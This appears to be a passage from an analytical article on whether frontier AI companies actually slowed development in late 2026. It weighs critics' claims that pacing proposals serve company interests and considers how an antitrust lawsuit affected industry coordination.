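| Company | What its leaders said | What it had done by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models | Gave METR employee-like access; delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks; began a 14-day wait before using new frontier models for research; held back general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse detection |
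| OpenAI | "We need to pace the frontier", without waiting for an exemption | Wrote safety cases before major training runs; paused training of its newest models on 25 September after a security incident; gave four outside assessors limited access |
| Google | No known public reply from Hassabis to the September essay | Continued planning the standards body; signed the White House Accord; reported no slowdown |
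| SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Signed the White House Accord; reported no slowdown |

Anthropic's delay is the only item in the table that clearly postpones a new model to slow the pace of development. OpenAI's pause in September was larger in some ways, but a security incident prompted it, and the company would probably have paused even without Amodei's essay.

Six weeks is also short compared with what Amodei said he wanted. It would take almost nine such delays to gain one year. A single delay postpones the next model without changing the speed of progress after that. A company that delays pretraining can also still improve its existing models in other ways, such as reinforcement learning.

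None of this looks much like four companies carrying out an agreement to slow down. If they had such an agreement, at least two of them seem to have ignored it. But outsiders can't see most training runs, so a modest slowdown at Google or SpaceXAI could have gone unnoticed.

### Do the proposals serve the companies' own interests?

Critics had been making this charge since the summer. Some read the July letter as an attempt by established companies to keep competitors out, according to The Next Web. In August, David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", referring to the agencies that issue driving licences in the US. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

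The criticism grew sharper after the September essay. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he will revise them whenever they hinder the company. As evidence, he notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public" and that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests a different motive, which is that spending billions on a race to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. A company that had concluded this would welcome a reason to spend less, particularly if its rivals had to do the same.

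Anthropic replied in a post on X, archived by The Code and apparently written by Amodei. The company says it tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier developers and help smaller competitors. SB 53 exempts companies below $500 million, and the testing process Anthropic has advocated is more rigorous for the most capable models. Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would restrain only the very best models and not those that are catching up, which "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs".

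The last point is only partly right. Suppose the leaders are six months ahead and agree to progress at half speed, while a challenger continues at full speed. The challenger catches up in a year, and the leaders lose the premium they can charge for having the best models. But once the challenger reaches the frontier, the speed limit applies to it too, so it can match the leaders but not overtake them. A leader that fears being overtaken might reasonably give up the premium for that protection.

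This is also in some tension with the September essay, in which Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both statements can be true if he meant that the leading developers would keep their positions relative to each other but lose ground to everyone else. But if a coordinated slowdown really has so little commercial cost, the cost explanation is much weaker, and the remaining obstacles are trust, politics and the law. His critics would reply that companies find cartels attractive because they can slow down together without losing commercial advantage.

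The details of the November proposal are better evidence of motive than either side's general claims. A company that wanted regulation mainly for its own benefit would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield compliant companies from lawsuits. Amodei opposed both. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that compliance "should not protect AI companies from liability". Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points, though he is otherwise a fairly severe critic. He doubts that leading the race is a good way to make it safer, and he concludes from Anthropic's record that it sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

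The companies' motives matter less if someone else writes the rules. Hanley and Rao dismiss the exemption request as a ruse but still want structured talks on AI safety. Karpf would rely more on the government, and cites former FTC chair Lina Khan's argument that the agency could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

### Did the lawsuit change anything?

The suit showed that the legal risk Amodei had described was real, at least in that someone would sue. The plaintiffs filed in six days and needed only public statements to do so. That supports Felstead's view that a company's lawyers have reason to worry even about cooperation that might turn out to be lawful. The suit also punishes candour, since the plaintiffs made Amodei's open question about whether coordination was legal part of their case against him.

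The companies did not become noticeably more careful about standards after 18 September, which suggests that fear of such suits was not governing their behaviour. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic kept planning their joint body, and all four defendants signed the White House Accord eleven days after the filing. A lawyer concerned only with antitrust would also have advised Pachocki against calling for industry-wide limits, because subscribers were already suing OpenAI for allegedly agreeing to such limits.

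Anthropic acted alone on the pace of AI development and asked for legislation, as a careful antitrust lawyer would recommend. But a company that distrusted its rivals would have done the same, and so would one that had watched the President call fears about AI "a hoax" two days after its chief executive asked for help. To set a joint limit, the companies would have to exchange figures for training runs and release dates. None is publicly known to have done that in the weeks before the suit or in the months since.
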